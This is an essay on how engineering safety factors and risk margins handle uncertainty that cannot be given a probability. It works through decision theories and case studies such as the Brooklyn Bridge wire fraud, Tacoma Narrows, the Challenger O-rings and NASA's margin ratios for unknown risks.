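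*Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) concludes that analysts should use probability theory for variation and interval analysis for ignorance. Analysts can also combine the two. In another of Ferson's problems, one factor lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other varies lognormally around a median of 5, with a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. An analyst who treats all values in the first factor's range as equally likely finds that the product falls below 1 about 15% of the time. If she assumes only that the factor lies within the range, the figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. If the product were a strength and anything below 1 broke, an engineer who designed for the 15% could see more than three times as many failures as she expected.

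Not knowing how two quantities depend on each other also leaves a range of possible probabilities. Ferson multiplies two lognormal quantities whose distributions are fully known and calculates how often the product exceeds 14. The probability is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 25% if their dependence is unknown.

Some specialists still want to use probabilities to represent ignorance. In the email exchange with Kaizer, Ullrika Sahlin proposed relative frequencies for aleatory uncertainty and subjective probabilities for epistemic uncertainty. An assessor who doubted a subjective probability would make it imprecise, then narrow it as she learned more. Ferson replied that even committed Bayesians distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but they represent both with probability distributions.

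### When nobody knows the worst case

An engineer who knows only the range of possible outcomes still needs a rule for choosing between designs. Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald put into its modern form in 1945, she picks the design whose worst outcome is best. If a rod of familiar steel will hold between 40 and 55 kilonewtons, and a rod of a new alloy between 30 and 90, she picks the familiar steel because its minimum strength is higher. To set a safety factor by this rule, she puts the largest error she thinks possible into the formula for n.

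Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, accepts this approach where an analyst can name a meaningful worst case, but often she can't. If she includes everything that the laws of science permit, the result may be too conservative to be useful, and if she understands the process poorly, she can't reliably tell the extreme from the impossible. Ben-Haim's example is long-range climate models, over which scientists disagree so much that it may be impossible to bound the errors with confidence.

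For such cases Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer, developed information-gap (info-gap) theory. The analyst asks how wrong her models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, rather than how bad the worst case is. She starts from her best estimate and finds the widest range around it in which every value still gives an acceptable result. Ben-Haim calls the size of that range the robustness of the decision. For the rod, if errors on both sides count equally, the robustness is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which the engineer can calculate without knowing the largest possible error.

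The most robust choice depends on the load the rod must carry. Suppose the engineer estimates that the familiar rod will hold 50 kilonewtons and the alloy rod 80, but expects percentage errors to be twice as large for the alloy. If the load is 20 kilonewtons, the familiar rod holds even if its strength is 60% below her estimate. The alloy can fall 75% short, but she halves this to 37.5% to account for its larger errors, so she prefers the familiar rod. If the load is 45 kilonewtons, the familiar rod can fall only 10% short and the alloy 44%, which she halves to 22%, so she prefers the alloy. Ben-Haim calls the choice between a known option and a more promising but less certain one an "innovation dilemma". He argues that in many situations, though not all, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even if nobody can say how likely.

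Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that this kind of robustness is local. It describes what happens near the estimate, but under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and the truth may lie far from it. On a web page, *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he complains that users of the theory start with what may be a wild guess, or even a rumour, and call the resulting decision robust. He calls this "voodoo" decision theory. He also argues that info-gap is not new, because its robustness model is a special case of Wald's maximin.

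Ben-Haim replies that it makes sense to ask how much error a decision can tolerate when nobody knows the maximum error. He says the analyst may be confident only near her models if the robustness is small, and over a wide area around them if it is large, but she has to judge for herself whether it is small or large. He grants that min-max and info-gap analyses sometimes recommend the same thing, but thinks min-max suits people who know a bound on their errors and info-gap suits people who don't.

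Sniedovich's objection matters less when the engineer is only deciding how thick to make a rod of one steel, since a thicker rod is stronger whatever the steel's true strength. It matters a great deal when she compares materials. If the alloy rod really holds 30 kilonewtons rather than 80, she chose the wrong rod for the load of 45, and she could not have known that from the 22%. Even with one steel, she has to decide whether surviving an error of 43% is enough. She can't do that without some idea of how far off her estimate might be, which is roughly the bound she was supposed to do without. Ben-Haim leaves that decision to her judgement, which I think concedes much of Sniedovich's point.

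### Do such uncertainties exist at all?

The Bayesian objection to Knight rests on people's choices as well as the degrees of belief they can state. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that we can measure a person's beliefs by the odds at which she will bet, and gave axioms for consistent choice that imply the laws of probability. L. J. Savage extended this approach in 1954, showing that if a person's choices obey his postulates, an observer can work out probabilities from them, whether or not she has any in mind.

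An engineer makes a bet whenever she chooses a design. Suppose $500 of extra steel would prevent an accident costing $50,000, and she decides not to buy it. If she cares only about average cost, she is acting as if the chance of the accident were below 1 in 100. On this view, there is no Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that cannot be given a probability), because every consistent decision about a margin implies a probability.

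Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for reasonable people who do not choose this way. He described two urns, one (Urn I) holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio and the other (Urn II) holding exactly 50 of each. A person wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit these choices, because if red is less likely in Urn I than in Urn II, black must be more likely in Urn I.

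Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. He offered a choice between two bets, and then between two others.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often preferred A to B and D to C. But C and D are the same bets as A and B, with $100 added if the ball is yellow. Savage's sure-thing principle says that a payment common to both options should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

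These were informal, hypothetical questions, many of them put to fellow theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over, and Ellsberg reports that Savage himself was in this group when last asked. The results also contradict Knight's claim that the man with the unknown urn has to bet at even chances.

Ellsberg showed that some careful people treat a poorly supported probability differently from a well-supported one, and will accept slightly worse odds to bet on the well-supported one. He did not claim to have proved them right. Many still preferred to bet on red from Urn II when it held only 49 red balls and 51 black.

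### What each side would pay for a margin

Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits these choices. A person calculates the average result of an option under her best estimate of the probabilities, and again under the worst probabilities she finds reasonable. She then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the best estimate a weight ρ between 0 and 1 that reflects her confidence in it.

Suppose the engineer's best estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $50,000 accident, but she thinks 1 in 50 would also be reasonable. A follower of Savage multiplies $50,000 by 1 in 1,000 and would pay up to $50 for steel that removed the risk. Someone who looked only at the worst reasonable probability would pay up to $1,000. With ρ = 1/4, Ellsberg's rule gives about $760, so she would buy the extra steel for $500. If more tests raised ρ to 3/4 and changed nothing else, the figure would drop to about $290,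 and she would not buy the steel at that price.

A Bayesian adds margin for ignorance, as the engineer did when she was unsure of the mean capacity, but adds it only once. Ellsberg imagines a defender of the axioms asking a cautious person why she is "double-counting" the worst possibilities, which her best estimate already includes. She answers that she knows her estimate rests on little evidence, and that she would rely on it only if the stakes were small.

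Besides requiring more steel, her caution can favour familiar options. Ellsberg points out that his rule does this, sometimes even at high risk, and that people's confidence in the familiar may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities".

The rule also fails if she can't exclude anything. If an accident were certain under the worst probabilities she found reasonable, then with ρ = 1/4 she would act as if its chance were about 75%. If she thought the thicker rod might also be certain to fail, the worst case would give her no reason to buy it.

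### Where a bound can come from

An engineer can sometimes find a bound without using probabilities. Suppose she pulls a rod to 30 kilonewtons before using it, and it holds. If the test did no damage, she knows that the rod can bear a steady pull of at least 30 kilonewtons. If the rod will carry a hanging tank that weighs 25 kilonewtons when full to the brim, she also knows the largest steady load. The rod will hold the tank, whatever the distribution of rod strengths at the mill and however often somebody overfills the tank.

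Both bounds are on quantities she was already comparing. Ferson's intervals and Ben-Haim's widening ranges also apply to numbers that an analyst has already put into a model. The rod that held 30 kilonewtons may still break by fatigue, and she would not discover this by trying a wider range of steady loads. A margin can therefore cover uncertainty about a quantity even when nobody can give a probability, as long as the uncertainty has a bound and the quantity is already in the calculation.

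## Can a margin protect against a failure mechanism nobody foresaw?

According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors should cover failure mechanisms that nobody knows about. But some engineers think that attention to safety factors distracts designers from the mistakes that cause most of the damage.

### What engineers expect a safety factor to cover

Drawing on earlier papers by Knoll and Moses, Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are supposed to compensate for:

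1. loads that turn out higher than the designer foresaw
2. material that turns out worse than the designer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for example in the design

The first two come from variation, which an engineer can often describe with a distribution, at least away from the tails. The other three are errors in the theory or in how people apply it, and Hansson thinks the calculation itself cannot allow for them. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic analysis. The analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson call safety factors indispensable for dangers that have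 no meaningful probability.

Fifty years earlier, A. M. Freudenthal had proposed replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, he treated the factor as the ratio of two random quantities, strength and load, and argued that no single value of it has engineering significance. He was right about the first two items on the list, since a safety factor means little unless the scatter in strength and load is known. But a probability calculated only from their distributions leaves out the other three items.

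Ditlevsen accepted that the calculation leaves out gross errors, such as forgetting a load or misreading a drawing. In *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) he argued that engineers should express safety as a pair of numbers. The first is the failure probability that reliability theory gives when it ignores gross errors. The second is some measure of how prone the structure is to fail because of them. He was responding to colleagues who wanted to merge the two with fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling vague judgements. He treated the two numbers as independent variables, which suggests that a designer has to work on each separately, perhaps with more steel for the first and better checking for the second.

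Thorburn and MacArthur made a stronger criticism in 1993, when new European codes were giving more weight to partial safety factors, which are separate factors for the various loads and materials. They thought that adjusting these factors affects a structure's cost and how well it serves its users, but that the greatest risk to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction. They believed that too much emphasis on the factors hides that risk.

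These engineers all agree that errors matter, but they disagree about whether extra steel protects against them. Hansson's list doesn't settle this, because it records what engineers intend a safety factor to do. The fourth item is especially hard to reconcile with Hansson's statement that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism.

*Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* recounts that engineers derived safety factors from experience before they had probabilistic methods. The structures that supplied this experience contained their builders' usual mistakes. If most of those structures stood, the factor was probably large enough to cover ordinary mistakes too, even though nobody had calculated it for that purpose. This is a decent argument for a structure that resembles its predecessors, but a weak one for a new type of structure, which may fail in ways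 the old ones could not.

### Why counting failures doesn't settle it

Structures usually fail because somebody overlooked something important, rather than because an exceptional load met exceptionally weak material. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* examined 23 major structural accidents, rating each against a list of statements about what might have gone wrong. Human error was the dominant reason. The ratings were subjective and the sample was small, so it would be unwise to turn the result into a percentage. But it agrees with the more recent view of Beck and colleagues that chance peaks in ordinary loads do not typically bring structures down.

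This is good evidence for Thorburn and MacArthur's claim about where the danger lies. It is much weaker evidence that margins don't help, because a list of failures leaves out every structure that contained a serious error and stood anyway. If a designer forgets a fifth of the load on a beam with a safety factor of 2, the beam will probably hold and nobody will investigate it. We would need to know how many such beams there are to judge how well margins protect against error.

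In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) observes that the Bayesian approach should in principle be able to deal with every uncertainty, but that practising engineers still add other safety measures, such as quality assurance and designing for robustness.

### Splitting the risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to see how much the disagreement matters. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. For a structure, the full probability of failure is

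P(failure) = P(failure given a sound model) × P(sound) + P(failure given an unsound model) × P(unsound).

Suppose the engineer has calculated a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, as in the earlier example with a safety factor of 2.10. She thinks there is a 1% chance that her model is unsound, and a 10% chance that the rod will fail if it is. Then

P(failure) = 0.00007 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00107,

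or about 1 in 1,000. This is fifteen times the figure she calculated, and about 94% of it comes from the second term.

The 1% is a guess, but error rates in other fields give it some support. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though staff have strong reasons to get the dose right. Nuclear testing is a closer comparison to structural design, and the JASON advisers guessed that about 2% of American nuclear tests had confounded their planners.

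The 10% is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit, in discussing the safety of a particle collider, that we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. Their first illustration uses 1 in 1,000 both for the chance that the argument is flawed and for the chance of disaster if it is. With those values the second term would be 1 in a million, and our engineer could ignore it. If she keeps the 1% but lowers the 10% to 0.7%, the two terms are about equal. Her total is therefore very sensitive to a number she can hardly estimate, which seems a good reason to report the two parts separately, as Ditlevsen does.

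When the calculated probability is close to zero, doubt about the model nearly always raises the total probability, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that in general, if a model is wrong, the true probability could just as well be lower than the calculated one.

Now suppose the engineer adds steel. Raising the safety factor from 2.10 to 2.53 takes about a fifth more capacity and lowers the calculated failure probability from 7 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. If the added steel doesn't change the chance of failure under an unsound model, the total failure probability falls only from 1.07 to 1.00 in 1,000. If it halves that chance, the total falls to about 0.5 in 1,000, and nearly all the benefit comes from an effect she has not calculated.

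She can say a little about when the extra steel would help. If we ignore scatter, a rod with a safety factor of n survives an unforeseen loss of up to 1 − 1/n of its capacity. That is 52% for the thinner rod, which has a factor of 2.10, and 60% for the thicker one, which has a factor of 2.53. The extra steel therefore prevents a failure only if the loss is between 52% and 60%, because both rods would survive a smaller loss and both would break under a larger one.

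The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo involved an error of this kind. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Planning for four times the lowest predicted yield would have covered an explosion of this size, even if the planners knew nothing about lithium-7. This margin would have been enough because the reaction changed a quantity the designers were already calculating, and by a factor of less than four.

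### Brooklyn Bridge

When Washington Roebling designed the main cables of the Brooklyn Bridge in the 1870s, nobody had built a bridge of that size with steel wire. He made the cables six times as strong as their load required. He explained in the *Report of the Chief Engineer of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge* (1877) that the weather would weaken the wire, the cable makers might do imperfect work, and the load would probably grow beyond the original plan, as he thought it nearly always did. He also needed some margin to keep the wire within its elastic limit, beyond which it stays stretched.

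Roebling accepted a margin of between two and three for the anchorages, the blocks of masonry that hold down the ends of the cables. He had only "granite and gravity" to deal with there, and he trusted both. He used no probabilities, but he gave the larger margin to the part where more could go wrong, including things he could describe only in general terms.

The bridge received wire that had failed inspection. Its trustees had given the contract to J. Lloyd Haigh, a Brooklyn manufacturer Roebling had warned them about, and Roebling had his inspectors test every ring of wire at the factory. Griggs (2016), in *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2*, describes how Haigh replaced approved wire with rejected wire, either overnight or by diverting the wagons on their way to the bridge. The rejected wire arrived with the good wire's certificates, and Haigh then submitted the good wire for testing again. The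 inspectors eventually noticed that the pile of rejected wire never grew.

By the time Roebling told the trustees in July 1878, as much as 221 tons of rejected wire had gone into the cables, and nobody could take it out. That was about 6.5% of the 3,400 tons he needed. Even if the bad wire had no strength at all, the safety factor would have fallen proportionally from six to only about 5.6. Roebling put the remaining factor at five or more. He may have been allowing for the splices, since workers joined lengths of about 600 feet end to end, and one bad length weakens the whole wire. He also had Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge, an increase of about 3%.

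In a letter quoted in *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment* (Sayenga, 2018), Roebling told the trustees that the cables were "perfectly safe, provided nothing further takes place". The condition mattered because the fraud had already used up some of the margin. With a safety factor of six, the cables had five times their load in reserve, and the fraud took about a fifth of that, which was then no longer available for rust or heavier traffic. Sayenga reports that mass-transit trains later loaded the bridge beyond its original capacity for a time.

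The bridge has stood since 1883, so the margin covered a deliberate fraud to which nobody had assigned a probability. This supports Hansson's fifth item, if human error includes dishonesty. It also suggests that Ditlevsen's two numbers are not fully independent, because thicker cables made the bridge less likely to fail from this gross error.

We can learn very little about unknown failure mechanisms from the wire fraud on the Brooklyn Bridge. Roebling had not foreseen that wagonloads of wire would be swapped, but he had allowed for imperfect wire, and weak wire reduces the strength of a cable in the way his calculation described. His inspectors also limited the amount of bad wire by discovering the fraud, and their records allowed him to estimate how much there was. If the swapping had continued until the cables were finished, the bridge's safety would have depended on how weak the rejected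 wire was.

Even now the factor of five covers only a steady pull. The bad wire is still inside the cables, hidden by the outer wrapping, along with the threaded couplings that join the lengths of wire. The grooves in the couplings' threads concentrate stress. Nobody recognised the long-term consequences in 1877, and engineers never used these couplings in a bridge again. Sayenga calls the bridge the world's largest experiment in metal fatigue. The result so far is encouraging, but a ratio of strength to load does not show how many more years of traffic the threads will withstand.

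### Tacoma Narrows

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November, in what Invention & Technology describes as a rather moderate wind of 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour, according to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers. The steady push of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so the bridge had a safety factor of about eight against the steady push of the wind that destroyed it.

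The federal government appointed three prominent engineers to investigate the failure. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, found no fault with the static design. They wrote that the bridge could "resist safely all static forces, including wind" that engineers usually considered for such structures (quoted in Griggs, 2022). It had failed because the wind made it oscillate.

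According to Irvine's description, a wind of 35 miles per hour kept the deck swinging for three hours on the morning of the collapse, with an amplitude of 1.5 feet. The wind then rose to 42 miles per hour and a support cable snapped at mid-span. The deck began to twist, completing one cycle every five seconds with an amplitude of up to 28 feet.

Flutter is a better explanation than resonance, the popular one. In flutter, the bridge's own motion sets the rhythm of the force on it. When the deck twists, it meets the wind at a different angle, and this changes the force of the wind on the deck. Above a certain wind speed, the changing force adds more energy in each cycle than friction and other losses remove, so a steady wind can make a small twist grow. Resonance instead requires a force that pushes at regular intervals matching the structure's natural rhythm, as when someone pushes a child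 on a swing. STRUCTURE rejects this explanation because the variation in the wind at the site could not have supplied the regular push.

Extra strength is a poor defence against a motion that keeps growing. If each twist is 5% larger than the one before, the amplitude doubles in about 14 cycles, or 70 seconds at five seconds per cycle. A deck that could survive twice the twist would then last about 70 seconds longer, if nothing else stopped the growth. A real deck behaves less simply, but its survival still depends mainly on whether the wind exceeds the critical speed for flutter. The designers had not calculated that speed, so they had no safety factor against it.

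The form of the deck added to the problem. Earlier suspension bridges of this type had open lattice trusses that let the wind through. The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge* explains that Tacoma was the first to use solid plate girders instead, which forced the wind above and below the deck. An engineer who wanted a stiffer deck might have chosen deeper girders of the same kind. These would have resisted bending better but exposed a larger surface to the wind, and without a theory of flutter she could not have known which effect would be greater.

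Extra material could have helped if it had been put in the right place. The bridge was unusually light, narrow and shallow for its length. A heavier, wider deck with an open truss would have been much harder to set twisting, even if its designer had never heard of flutter. Some older bridges may have been protected in this way without their designers knowing it. But that protection came from the position and shape of the material, which a safety factor for the cables doesn't specify.

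The mechanism was not beyond human knowledge, either, since marching soldiers had set suspension bridges swinging and brought them down at Broughton in 1831 and at Angers in 1850. The Bridge Failure Database's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge* entry gives the cause as "limited knowledge", a limitation the whole profession shared. The design met the accepted theory of the day, and its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was "completely at a loss" to explain the collapse, according to *Lessons from failure*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT). Even the federal board could only partly explain it, blaming the random action of turbulent wind.

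### The O-rings of the space shuttle

People had watched the deck at Tacoma sway for four months without thinking it dangerous. NASA officials made a similar mistake with the space shuttle and described it in terms of safety factors.

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. On several flights the gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, and on one of these flights the deepest erosion was a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. NASA therefore claimed "a safety factor of three". In January 1986 a seal failed on Challenger, and the shuttle broke up with seven people on board.

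The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that this was not a safety factor. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The crack shows that the design is wrong, not that it has a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Similarly, the designers had not meant the rings to erode, so any erosion meant that something was happening that they did not understand.

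A true safety factor of three would have required some reason to believe that the next erosion would be less than three times as deep as the last. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was based on curve fitting rather than an understanding of the joint. The model assumed that erosion depth grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber. If that were right, the heat would have had to rise to more than six times its previous level to triple the erosion depth.

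However, some measurements lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half of it. This scatter alone could turn an erosion of one-third of the radius into two-thirds. Feynman found similar uncertainties in the formula's other constants, and a second doubling would take the erosion to four-thirds of the radius, well past the point of failure. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint.

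Feynman noted that blow-by, the escape of gas past a ring, showed that a seal might also fail when the ring was intact or only partly eroded. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected gas pressure to close the gap that the ring had to seal, but tests in 1977 showed that the pressure opened it, according to a 1986 account from the American Institute of Physics. The ring then had to spring back quickly enough to fill the gap, but the rubber lost its resilience in the cold. A cold, stiff ring could let gas through without eroding, so the ratio of one radius to a third of a radius did not account for this way of failing.

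Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, a part could fly for only half as long as two sample parts had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and 1,375 seconds became the new limit. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than that had cracks. Officials justified the limit by counting only a broken blade as a failure, although the aviation regulator that NASA took the original rule from also counted a crack. An engineer can always enlarge a safety factor by changing what counts as failure.

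### When extra capacity helps against the unforeseen

A margin covers an unforeseen cause only under the same two conditions as any other error. The cause has to act through the quantity that has the margin, as Haigh's wire did, and its effect has to be smaller than the margin. NASA had no good reason to assume that the erosion of the rings met the second condition. Tacoma Narrows suggests a third condition, that the effect must not grow with whatever the designer adds to create the margin, since a deeper plate girder might have increased the force of the wind on the bridge.

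The third condition is easy to overlook because we tend to think of extra material as harmless. Roebling faced a mild version of the problem with the anchor plates, the large castings that hold the ends of the chains inside the masonry. He knew that metal in a large casting is seldom as strong per square inch as the same metal in a small one, so he kept the plates no more than three inches thick. If doubling the thickness of a casting lowers the strength of its metal by 20%, the casting becomes only 1.6 times as strong. If doubling the thickness lowered the metal's strength by more than half, the thicker casting would be weaker than the original.

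An engineer cannot check these conditions for a mechanism she has not thought of. But she knows that many causes act through ordinary load and strength, including rust, fraud, careless work, heavier traffic and arithmetic errors, and a thicker rod can help against these even if she did not foresee each one. That seems to me the sound part of the standard account. The fourth item on Hansson's list goes further than the evidence if "unknown failure mechanisms" includes flutter, or rubber that stiffens in the cold. Extra material might happen to help against those, but she has no reason to expect that from a safety factor.

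For such mechanisms it is usually better to reduce the chance that the model is unsound. Suppose an independent check would catch nine out of ten unsound models before construction. In the earlier example, it would lower the chance of an unsound model from 1% to 0.1%, and the total probability of failure from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.7 in 10,000. The extra fifth of steel lowered the probability of failure by only about 7% when it did nothing against the unforeseen. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, especially arguments that rest on different theories, so that one can hold if another fails. The check has to be truly independent, though, because a second engineer using the accepted theory would have approved the bridge at Tacoma.

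The designer can also add a different kind of protection. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. Lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship, if passengers have time to reach them.

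The *Titanic* had sixteen compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. This gave it a margin against a hole in the hull, but the iceberg flooded more than four. The ship carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed it was unsinkable. The ability to survive one more flooded compartment would have helped only if the damage had stopped there, but more lifeboats could have saved people however many compartments flooded.

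## Can past surprises tell us how large a margin should be?

When the engineer split her risk into two parts, she could calculate the chance of failure if her model was sound but had to guess the chance if it wasn't. She could replace the guess with a count if she had records of many similar systems, showing how often analysts expected each to fail and how often it did. NASA has records of roughly this kind for rockets. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used them to estimate how much analysts should add to a calculated accident probability for what they have missed.

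In their terms, an unknown risk is an accident scenario missing from the risk model, so it falls under completeness uncertainty. An underappreciated risk is one that the model includes with too low a probability, usually because a number or formula is wrong.

Benjamin and colleagues apply their margin to a probability rather than a strength. NASA sets a threshold, the highest probability of losing a crew from all causes together that it will tolerate. Analysts can calculate only the known risk, so they must show that it is far enough below the threshold to leave room for the rest. NASA already required reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but not for safety. Costs had often far exceeded the first estimates, by a factor of about 3 for the Apollo programme and 4.6 for the Space Shuttle, after adjusting for inflation. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that the same causes distorted safety estimates,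 where errors are harder to notice because nobody can observe a probability directly.

### The Shuttle with and without hindsight

Two Shuttle crews died, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. In 1982 a contractor estimated from engineering judgement that the chance of losing the crew on a flight was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another contractor relied more on data and estimated about 1 in 35.

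By the end of the programme, NASA had a detailed risk model that included the lessons of both accidents. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied this model to the Shuttle as it was at important earlier flights and calculated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight.

Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without hindsight. They kept the model but replaced the probabilities of two scenarios, debris striking the Shuttle during ascent and a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, with the much lower values that NASA assigned at the end of the programme. The result represents what a careful analyst would have calculated if neither accident had happened. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the risk with hindsight was about 5 times the risk without it, and before the 87th flight it was about 3 times.

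Both figures in each ratio are calculations, and nobody made the careful analysis at the time. The "true" risk is also uncertain. If it was 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had only a 1 in 8 chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, which it did. A risk half as large would fit those flights at least as well, and would lower the ratio from 5 to about 2.5. The ratio could also be too low, because both calculations leave out any scenario that never happened and that nobody thought of.

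Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that risk studies made after Challenger were still far too optimistic. NASA's 1995 assessment put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 131, and an unpublished one in 1998 put it at 1 in 234, five years before Columbia broke up.

### Launch failures and reactor accidents

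Benjamin and colleagues also looked at 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of them flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches in their first five flights failed (28%). Across all 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 launches failed (about 7%). The failure rate in the first five flights was therefore about four times the overall rate.

That comparison shows how much launchers improved, which is different from how badly analysts underestimated the risk. Nobody had made a probabilistic risk assessment for the early launchers, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the "known" risk from the flight records too. The American Atlas rocket had its first ten failures in 19 flights, an initial failure rate of 53%, which they estimated at about 3 times the known risk. The multiple was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were developed in a great hurry during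 the Cold War, and about 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

While unknown and underappreciated risks dominated, the failure probability of each launcher roughly followed the curve

P(x) = P(0) × e^(−0.018x),

where x is the number of flights so far. It halves about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues explain the similar pace by a common policy, which was to remove the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared.

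This curve fits Hamlin's results for the Shuttle poorly. It implies a 36% fall in risk over 25 flights, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The risk then changed in steps. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. After NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia lowered it by about 35%.

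The evidence from nuclear power comes closer to a test of a prediction. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full modern risk assessment of a reactor, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for an American commercial reactor. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three core melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, or 4 times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 years of combined operation, which is 10 times the predicted rate.

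Three accidents are too few to estimate the multiple precisely. If the prediction had been right for reactors everywhere, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, and three or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the multiple runs from about 0.8 to 12. The multiple also depends on what counts as one accident. Benjamin and colleagues count the three core melts at Fukushima as one accident because they had a single initiating event. Counting them separately would raise the multiple from 4 to between 6 and 7.

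### The recommended ratios

Benjamin and colleagues used this evidence to draw up guidelines for a system that has not yet flown or operated. Their "margin ratio" is the missing risk divided by the known risk, so the total risk is the known risk multiplied by one plus the ratio.

| Margin ratio | Total risk ÷ known risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
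| About 1 | 2 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology, new integration, scaling beyond existing knowledge or tight coupling between parts | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; a tendency to hierarchy; significantly new technology, integration, scaling or tight coupling | Atlas, first 75 flights |
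| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure and a new kind of design, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if NASA had made the post-Columbia changes from the start |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; a tendency to hierarchy; a new kind of design | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors and human error, anecdotally |
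| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; a rigid hierarchy; technology new or scaled well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights |

Suppose analysts calculate a 1 in 500 chance of losing a new spacecraft, and its project matches the conditions for a ratio of 4. The missing risk is then 4 in 500, which brings the total to 5 in 500, or 1 in 100. If NASA will tolerate no more than 1 in 100, the project has just enough margin.

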